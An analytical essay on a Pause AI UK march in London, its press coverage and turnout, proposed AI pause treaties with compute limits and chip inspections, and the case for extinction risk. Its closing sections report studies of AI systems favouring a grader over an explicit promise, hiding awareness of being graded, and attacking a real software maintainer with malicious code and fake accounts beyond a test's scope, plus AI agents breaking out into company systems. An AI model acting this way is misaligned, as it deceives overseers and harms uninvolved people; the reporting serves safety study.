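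Bir's interviews spread in a similar way. Albeu's *Protestë në Londër për frenimin e IA-së së avancuar* (2026) opens by lightly rewording his first sentence, and another Albanian site, Syri, used almost the same headline as Anadolu. A search for the march would therefore find at least five reports of "hundreds" of marchers in two languages, but they probably all come from two journalists at one agency.

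| Report | Marchers | Source given for the number | What the marchers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anadolu, 22 November | Hundreds | None | Stricter regulation |
| CiudadCCS, 22 November | About 1,000 | None | A pause under an international treaty, and binding rules |
| Anadolu, 24 November | Hundreds | None | A pause and stricter regulation |
| Mills, 7 December | Around 1,000 | None | A formal moratorium |

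The biggest difference is in the demand. Çetinkaya's report mentions stricter regulation but doesn't mention that the organisers wanted companies to stop training new models. He translated the group's name as "Yapay Zekayı Durdur", or "Stop AI", which loses the idea of a temporary halt. Turkish readers therefore learned of a demand that many governments and even some AI companies could accept. The speakers may have asked for no more than that, or Çetinkaya may have summarised a more radical request in familiar terms. Bir's report two days later mentioned the pause in its first sentence.

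Hernández gave the clearest account of the group's aims, including the treaty. Much of the rest of her article is background on the British AI industry. She cited a figure of 130,400 AI-related jobs in 2025, up 51% in a year, from a government study, and noted that London has just over half of the registered head offices of British AI firms. She was probably not at the march, since she could have written this background without being there and took her one quotation from other media.

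Bir gave more of the reasons for the protest. He mentioned the July break-out, in which AI agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and cited a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that existing safeguards may not keep up with the technology. He left out the route, the placards and the speakers, so readers need both Anadolu reports for a reasonable picture of the day.

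Neither Anadolu nor CiudadCCS quoted anyone who disagreed with the marchers or included a response from Downing Street or the AI companies. This is normal for a short news item about a protest, but it meant that readers saw the prediction of superintelligence within a year or two without being told that many researchers expect it much later.

No report of the march has turned up from a British national newspaper or broadcaster, including the BBC, although the march began outside its building. Some may exist, since a brief item on a website or a regional bulletin is easy to miss. The February march received more attention, though it was probably smaller. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists coverage of it in The Independent, The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review.

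The march may have lacked British coverage because a protest against AI was no longer a novelty. In February the organisers could offer journalists the largest protest ever held about AI alone. By November the public had heard much more alarming things from people inside the AI companies, and a few hundred marchers were competing for attention with London's other demonstrations that weekend. Whatever the reason, the lack of British coverage was a weakness for a march aimed at the prime minister, because reports in Ankara and Caracas put little pressure on a British leader.

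### Several hundred or about a thousand

Anadolu's "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 people to more than 900. Çetinkaya used the same Turkish word, *yüzlerce*, for the November march and for the one in February, when the crowd probably peaked at about 300. His report therefore doesn't show whether the march had tripled in size or not grown at all.

Two Anadolu journalists put the turnout at "hundreds", which counts slightly against the top of that range. A journalist who thought there were 900 people would often write "nearly a thousand", because it sounds more impressive and is just as accurate.

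The figure of 1,000 is more precise but has weaker support. Hernández, writing in Caracas, named no source for it. Mills published the same figure two weeks later, also without a source, in an article about a different march. Mills may have taken it from an earlier report or from the same original source as Hernández, so the two articles can't be treated as independent counts.

The number may have come from the organisers. Bir's sentence saying that "more than 300" people joined the February march is almost identical to one in PauseAI's press release of 28 February, but he cited no source. Hernández gave the same figure and a similar description. Both journalists were evidently willing to use the group's numbers without attribution, whether they got them directly or through another source, and Hernández may have done so again for November. Bir seems to have had the group's material but wrote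 only "hundreds" for November, so he either had no count from the organisers for that march or chose not to use it.

Pause AI UK has a fairly good record on reporting turnout, although organisers have an obvious reason to count generously. In February the group gave a lower figure than its partner Pull the Plug, and later softened that figure slightly. A figure of 1,000 from Pause AI UK would therefore deserve some trust, but no press release from the group with a November count has turned up. In February it published one on the day.

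The estimates may be compatible. Hernández's phrase, *cerca de mil*, can mean "nearly a thousand" as well as "about a thousand", and a crowd of 850 would fit both her article and Anadolu's. "Several hundred" is the safest description, and between 400 and 900 people seems most likely.

A march of this size is small enough to count. A thousand people walking five abreast make 200 rows, which would pass a fixed point in under ten minutes. Anyone who filmed the whole column from one spot could still determine the turnout by counting the people in the footage. Photographs are much less useful, because they miss everyone outside the frame and, on a busy shopping street, may include passers-by.

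### The turnout and the seven-month doubling

Pause AI UK had said that its protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months, and it wanted its next one to be at least twice as large as the march at King's Cross. From 28 February to 21 November is 266 days, or 8.7 months. At the stated rate, protests would grow by a factor of just under 2.4 over that period (2^(8.7/7)).

The prediction then depends on the starting figure. It is about 710 people based on the February crowd of 300, about 1,190 based on Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, and about 360 based on the 150 who may have come with Pause AI UK.

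The same formula works in reverse, giving the doubling time that each possible turnout in November would imply:

| Turnout on 21 November | Starting from 150 | Starting from 300 | Starting from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.7 months | No growth | Decline |
| 400 | 6.2 months | 21 months | Decline |
| 600 | 4.4 months | 8.7 months | 33 months |
| 700 | 3.9 months | 7.1 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 3.2 months | 5.0 months | 8.7 months |

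Every turnout in the table except the last would count as "hundreds", so Anadolu's reports are consistent with a decline, with the seven-month trend and with growth almost twice as fast. They also don't show whether the group met its target of about 600 people. A turnout of 1,000 would have beaten the target and, starting from 300, would mean that the protests were doubling about every five months.

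The starting figure of 500 is the least suitable of the three because it included people who attended the indoor assembly after the February march, whereas Anadolu reported that the November protest ended at Downing Street. The choice between 300 and 150 is harder. The November reports name only Pause AI UK as the organiser, which makes 150 the fairer comparison. But Miller thought 150 was too low, and some of Pull the Plug's supporters may also have marched in November. Around 200 is a reasonable compromise, from which the seven-month trend would give about 475 marchers.

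On that basis the group probably kept up with its trend and may well have beaten it. But the events of September make the turnout poor evidence for steady exponential growth. Miller told Foot that the group had grown for three years along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI", and that after Coxon's resignation "it has all completely changed". A large crowd in November may therefore reflect an unusual burst of publicity that might not happen again. A crowd of 475 would fit the old curve, but it would be disappointing given the tens of thousands of new sign-ups.

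The speed of growth affects the group's strategy. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a future in which the doubling continues until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations for a global pause. A reader who worked through this scenario expected 600 marchers by October 2026. The reader also pointed out that one group of forecasters estimated that AI would surpass top human experts in February 2029.

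If a crowd of 300 in February 2026 doubled every seven months, it would reach about 10,600 by February 2029 and a million at the end of 2032. To bring a million people to Westminster by February 2029, the protests would have to double about every three months from the start. Only the most favourable combination in the table, growth from 150 marchers to 1,000, comes close to that rate.

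## What the marchers demanded and how a pause would work

Reports of the November march described three different demands: stricter regulation, a law written for the most advanced systems, and what Mills called a "formal moratorium". The moratorium is closest to Pause AI UK's own position and is the only one of the three that would halt an AI company's most important work.

### Regulation, legislation and a stop

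Under stricter regulation, a company could still train models of any size, but it would have to test them more thoroughly before release, publish the results and report accidents. Ministers could achieve some of this without a new law, by giving existing regulators firmer instructions or pressing companies to let the AI Security Institute examine each model early. However, companies face no penalty for breaking voluntary arrangements, and Google faced none when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

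Legislation could turn those promises into legal duties, with fines for breaking them. It could also require a licence before anyone sells an advanced model in Britain, which would give the state some control over models trained in America. Parliament would have to define which models the law covers, and the government would need a regulator whose staff understand the technology well enough to argue with the companies. Companies would face costs and delays but could keep building advanced models.

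A temporary stop is much more drastic, because a company would have to cancel or postpone every training run above the limit, however good its test results were. The British state would need the power to halt a run and a way to monitor activity in the country's large data centres. It would also need an agreement with other governments, because companies can train their models abroad.

| Demand | Could a company train a larger model? | What Britain would need | Would it work in Britain alone? |
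|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter regulation | Yes, with more testing and disclosure | Firmer instructions or powers for existing bodies | Largely |
| Control by legislation | Yes, if it met the legal conditions | An Act, a capable regulator and penalties | Partly, through access to the British market |
| Temporary stop | No, until safeguards exist | An Act, inspectors in data centres and a treaty | Hardly at all |

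A stop would need legislation, so anyone who marched for a stop presumably wants a law too. But many people who want a law on testing would oppose a stop. A prime minister could therefore easily satisfy part of the crowd by passing a testing law that doesn't delay any training runs.

### PauseAI's proposal, step by step

The federation has published several versions of its plan for a pause. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, to halt the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Four months later, PauseAI (2025) described the pause as "temporary" and no longer favoured ordinary treaty-making, which it considered slow and easy to block. It now wanted a faster process that involved both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. Those two conditions are hard to combine, because if the treaty can't work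 without the United States and China, either of them can block it by staying away.

The treaty would create an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A developer would need the agency's permission before training a model above a certain size and again before releasing it. Before a release, the agency would look for dangerous capabilities, partly through "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

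PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example of the size at which a developer would need permission to train a model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A billion is very few by current standards, and models of that size can run on a phone. An agency that used this figure as its threshold would get more applications from universities and small firms than it could handle.

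Above a much higher limit, the treaty would ban training altogether unless the developer could guarantee safety. A model would reach this limit if it met any one of three conditions:

- It has more than a trillion parameters.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the arithmetic operations that make up training compute.
- Its developer expects it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

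GPT-4 scored about 86% on that exam, so the exam condition still indirectly compares new models with GPT-4. It would also catch a model that needed little compute, but only if its developer predicted the score honestly.

The version that Pause AI UK supports adds a veto for groups of countries. Even after the agency had judged a superhuman system safe, a large enough group could block its release because it objected to the instructions the system would receive or to the values its developers had given it. Countries that feared missing out on the benefits could use the veto to bargain for a share, and democracies could use it against a government that planned to oppress its own people with AI. The proposal doesn't settle how large the group would have to be. The size matters a great deal because the veto would be one of the few checks on an extremely powerful agency, which would control any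 superhuman system before its release and could use it to enforce the treaty.

Enforcement would rely on tracking computer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) builds a framework around this idea and calls it a "Compute Pause Button". PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, co-wrote the paper.

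### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Pause AI UK generally leaves treaty wording to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed so far. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and borrows heavily from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

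An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, which would give each country a veto. A technical body under the council would manage the details. In an emergency its director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing one. A developer training a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to open its code and data to inspectors beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without restriction.

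Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into facilities it had declared to the technical body. The rule would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models.

Inspectors would then check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so with slower connections a company could still run its existing models for customers but could not train new ones.

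A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council acts by consensus, so America or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this weakness by having both powers run independent intelligence efforts and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

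If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a country could take "Protective Actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as air strikes on data centres. The draft is unusually blunt because Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. They may be right, but under this clause faulty intelligence about one building could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. The council would review each action, but probably too late to prevent retaliation.

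A country could leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters, and the other members could still act against it afterwards.

### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can work out in advance which side of it a training run will fall. The text that a model learns from comes in "tokens", which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The usual estimate is therefore:

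Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24, FLOP. If the developer has 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (about 40% of an H100's advertised speed at a common level of precision), together they perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second. The run would then take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

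The same 1,000 chips would reach the various thresholds at very different times:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of crossing it | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 | Inspection and permission | 7 hours |
| MIRI draft, limit for new models | 10^24 | Ban | 29 days |
| PauseAI proposal | 10^25 | Ban unless safety is guaranteed | 289 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents | 289 days |
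| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | 7.9 years |

The model in the example would exceed MIRI's limit by a fifth. It would be well under the compute limit in PauseAI's plan, but it would need the agency's permission and might still fail the exam condition. The EU's extra duties wouldn't normally apply to it, and California's rules would apply only if it were more than 80 times larger.

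The European and Californian laws require developers to give the public more information and take more care when their models exceed a compute threshold, but they let companies continue training. A pause would also use compute as the measure, but would prohibit anyone from building models above the limit.

MIRI's limit is also low compared with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a low number to leave a margin for error.

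### Better algorithms and other ways around the limit

A fixed threshold gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after four years what takes 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP today (3^4 is 81). Developers could then train much more dangerous models without exceeding the threshold.

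Regulators could lower the threshold to keep pace, but this soon becomes impractical. After four years it would have to be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could own without inspection, could do that much training in about nine days. After a few more years of progress, the treaty would cover ordinary home computers.

MIRI's draft would restrict the research itself, prohibiting work on faster AI chips and on making general-purpose AI cheaper to train or much more capable. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They say they dislike restricting research but can't see how a halt would last without it.

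I think they are right about the logic, and it makes a pause considerably less appealing.

Research is harder to monitor than data centres, which are large buildings with visible power supplies, because ideas can pass between two people in conversation. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing prohibited work, which would be a major restriction on universities in a free country. PauseAI mentions limits on publishing algorithms only as a long-term policy to consider, but if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a pause would need them almost from the start.

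Companies have also changed how they use compute. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tan objected that PauseAI's plan dates from a time when progress came from ever larger training runs. More progress now comes from inference, or running a finished model. A model that spends longer on a problem often gives a better answer, although its parameters haven't changed. Companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

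Reinforcement learning is the easier of the two to regulate. It changes a model's parameters, so MIRI's draft counts it as training, and the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop a company from using large amounts of compute to improve an old model this way.

Inference is much harder, because the draft deliberately lets people keep using existing models. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. A data centre answering customers' questions may look much like one where thousands of copies of a model are doing AI research. The draft answers this objection less well than any other. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough for the problem to matter much. The models of late 2026 are far better at research,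 so a treaty signed now would probably need controls on inference that the draft leaves out.

### China and hidden data centres

The most familiar objection to a pause is that China would carry on while the West stopped. Scher and colleagues accept this as an argument against stopping alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. Their draft therefore begins with an agreement between the two powers, which would then use access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions to press other countries to join.

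Whether China would agree to a pause depends on whether its leaders think superintelligence can be controlled. If they thought it would escape anyone's control, they would have no reason to want it first, but if they thought they could control it, they would see an enormous prize and a strong reason to cheat. The same is true of American leaders, and in September 2026 the US government was at least as big an obstacle as the Chinese government. That month, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed pushback from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown and reported that the White House did not want to lose its lead over China.

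The history of arms control is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, but the START treaty of 1991 required each to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. However, AI chips, unlike warheads, earn a great deal of money and have civilian uses. The same chip can run a hospital's software and later train a forbidden model.

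Small-scale cheating would also be easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The 1,000 chips in the worked example would exceed MIRI's limit in 29 days, and 100 chips would exceed it in under ten months.

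A secret site with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so it could break the treaty without coming close to the most advanced models. It would become a serious danger only if training became much more efficient in the meantime. Chip inspections and research restrictions therefore depend on each other, and a treaty with only one of them would probably fail.

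Sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers would help find hidden chips. Chips could eventually report their own location and activity, but Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that a determined government couldn't fool. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or make sure the chips stayed switched off.

### Lost benefits and a rush at the end

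A pause would have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would give up useful AI and that industry and financial markets would suffer. People could keep using today's models, and the technical body could exempt specialised systems for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But the world would go without new general-purpose models and any discoveries that would have come sooner with them.

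Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI is and how long the pause lasts. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years would find a five-year delay to better medicines acceptable. To someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000, a pause of several decades would probably seem to do more harm than good. These two people could disagree about whether to sign a treaty even if they agreed on how it would work.

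Another worry is that companies would spend the pause preparing to race. If factories kept producing chips and researchers kept finding better methods, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended, giving people less time to adapt than gradual progress would. PauseAI itself warns that a badly designed pause can backfire.

MIRI's draft deals with this by letting the council cap the number of AI chips made each year and by restricting research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its industry, which would give others plenty of time to respond. They rejected the idea because it would take away the AI that people already use. Keeping the chips makes the treaty easier to accept, but a government that abandoned the pause could quickly resume training in its existing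 data centres.

### What Britain could do alone

By MIRI's estimate, even the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, and Britain would gain far less. A British ban on large training runs would mostly affect work that companies could do in other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could train its models in American data centres. Britain would probably lose some jobs and investment, with almost no change in the worldwide risk.

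Pause AI UK's better argument is that Britain can bring other countries together. It hosted the first AI safety summit, and its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their second-largest offices there. On 1 December, ten days after the march, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that the prime minister was urging world leaders to agree on safeguards before the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester. Safeguards could mean much less than a pause, but negotiations for one might begin at such a summit.

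Britain would have less influence once the negotiations became serious. It wouldn't have a seat on MIRI's proposed council at the start, although the council could invite it to discussions or add it later. PauseAI's proposal to give groups of countries a veto would suit Britain better, provided it could find enough allies.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

In February, Demis Hassabis was the only chief executive PauseAI could count as supporting a pause in principle. That changed quickly after Jacob Coxon resigned. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on Saturday 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another.

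Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered the most detailed plan. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he wanted frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, entry badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate, and then to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be hard.

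Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing" development and closer cooperation across the industry, and his company called for mandatory national safety requirements. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said AI needed to slow down. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

None of this is an agreement to pause, since a company can slow down and still train a larger model every year. The promises also commit the companies to little as long as they depend on everyone else. As Huamani and Chan pointed out, each company could in theory slow its own work at any time, but competition and the prospect of record-breaking share sales give it reasons not to. OpenAI did put off its share sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, which is more convincing than a statement.

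Outside evaluators with desks and badges at the companies would be useful whatever the companies' motives, because a treaty would need inspectors who know how a frontier laboratory works, and hardly anyone outside the companies does yet. The statements also strengthened the case for marching to Downing Street, because executives who will stop only if others do are asking for something governments have to arrange.

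### When would a pause end?

Joseph Miller told Foot, "If we do pause, then we can get things under control." Neither he nor the federation has explained in much detail how anyone would know that things were under control. PauseAI would allow training to resume once developers could guarantee safety and the systems were under democratic control. If alignment turned out to be impossible, PauseAI would make the pause permanent.

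A guarantee is also a standard that no other industry meets. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines never prove that the next flight will land, and regulators accept a very small risk based on long experience. A treaty could similarly state how much risk is acceptable. But an airline can learn from a crash and fly again, whereas there may be no second attempt with superintelligence.

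Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Strong controls on misuse would also have to be in place, along with a single, internationally monitored project to build the next systems carefully. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. These conditions appear in their discussion of the treaty, not in its articles, which give it unlimited duration.

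Safety methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and researchers couldn't test this during a pause because they couldn't build more capable models. The draft treaty allows the technical body to approve larger training runs for safety evaluations. This would help, but each exception would bring the world a little closer to the systems the treaty is supposed to prevent.

Some researchers hope to shorten a pause by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with it. Their caution is reasonable, but it rules out the most obvious way to keep a pause short.

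PauseAI would let its proposed agency decide whether the conditions had been met, though groups of countries could object. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would both have to agree to raise the limits permanently, so either government could keep the pause in place indefinitely, whatever the scientists thought.

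## The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction

A treaty to halt frontier AI would cost a great deal, and few people would want one unless AI threatened something as serious as human survival. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Companies may soon build AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, including the ones that bring power, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
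2. Developers cannot yet reliably give such systems the goals they intend, or check which goals a system has.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals could have both a reason and the means to take control from people.
4. Competition may lead companies to build such systems anyway.

If all four premises are true, there is a serious chance that humanity will permanently lose control of its future and possibly go extinct. Every premise is uncertain, so people who accept the logic can still disagree widely about the size of the danger.

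The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in 2021. Carlsmith limited the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. A system's "goal" here means an outcome that its behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change, whether or not the system is conscious or has feelings. A goal is "wrong" if the developers did not intend it, even if it is close to what they wanted. "Taking control" means gaining enough power that people can no longer correct the system or switch it off.

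Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity permanently losing power, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Showing that AI could cause extinction requires a further step, which campaigners often leave out.

### How soon AI could outperform people

The best recent evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers study internal data for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a computer can mark the answer, for example by running a set of tests on a program.

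Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the estimate in more detail. METR's researchers used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers also interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment.

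METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping Anthropic's staff with their research. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without that help. Such help is an early form of the recursive self-improvement that worried Jacob Coxon.

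However, Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.1, there would be almost no effect to explain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

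*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. The acceleration may not extend to "messy" work, where nobody can specify a good answer in advance. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

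Forecasters who look at the whole economy expect a slower change. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

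Both results could be right. METR measured one company's progress on tasks with clear answers, whereas the panel had to imagine AI beating very good lawyers, managers and teachers at everything they do. If the panel assumed the old rate of progress when it gave 2050 as the date, permanently doubling that rate would bring the date forward to about 2038, and multiplying it by 1.4 would bring it forward to about 2043. But the panel may already have allowed for some acceleration, and automating the slowest occupation could depend on something that benchmarks don't measure.

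A median can also hide much disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of those forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

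The extinction argument also doesn't depend on AI mastering every profession. A system that was superhuman at AI research and hacking but mediocre at family law would meet Carlsmith's definition long before it reached the panel's milestone.

### Do AI systems have the goals their developers intend?

Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on difficult tasks, usually with an automatic grader supplying the scores. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will normally score well, but so will a model whose only goal is a high score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

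*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

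| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking the promise more often when the leadership cared less about honesty. The late version clearly sided with the grader, and its written reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, where neither option was better, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual scenario.

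The versions in the study never reached the public, and o3 is an old model by late 2026 standards. Safety training might have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested and can't rule out that another difference between the two sets of documents influenced the models. Pursuing a high score is also very different from trying to rule the world. The finding matters mainly because ordinary training made the problem worse without anyone intending it.

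A model that seeks approval from graders is also harder to check, because it may do well on a safety test for the same reason that it does well in training. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of its Opus 4.8 model showed signs that the model was aware of being graded but did not put this into words.

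Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a more dramatic failure in July 2026, in a test that asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and some of its usual safeguards were off. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

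This happened more than once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted ten such runs out of 122 across all the models in the evaluation, so nearly all of the cases involved Mythos 5.

During the attack, the model's reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated. This might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test,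 and let the model continue.

Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. The model could evidently identify an attack as harmful when asked and still carry one out while working.

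Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would hurt real people. The result depends somewhat on wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that this was partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised simulations too readily.

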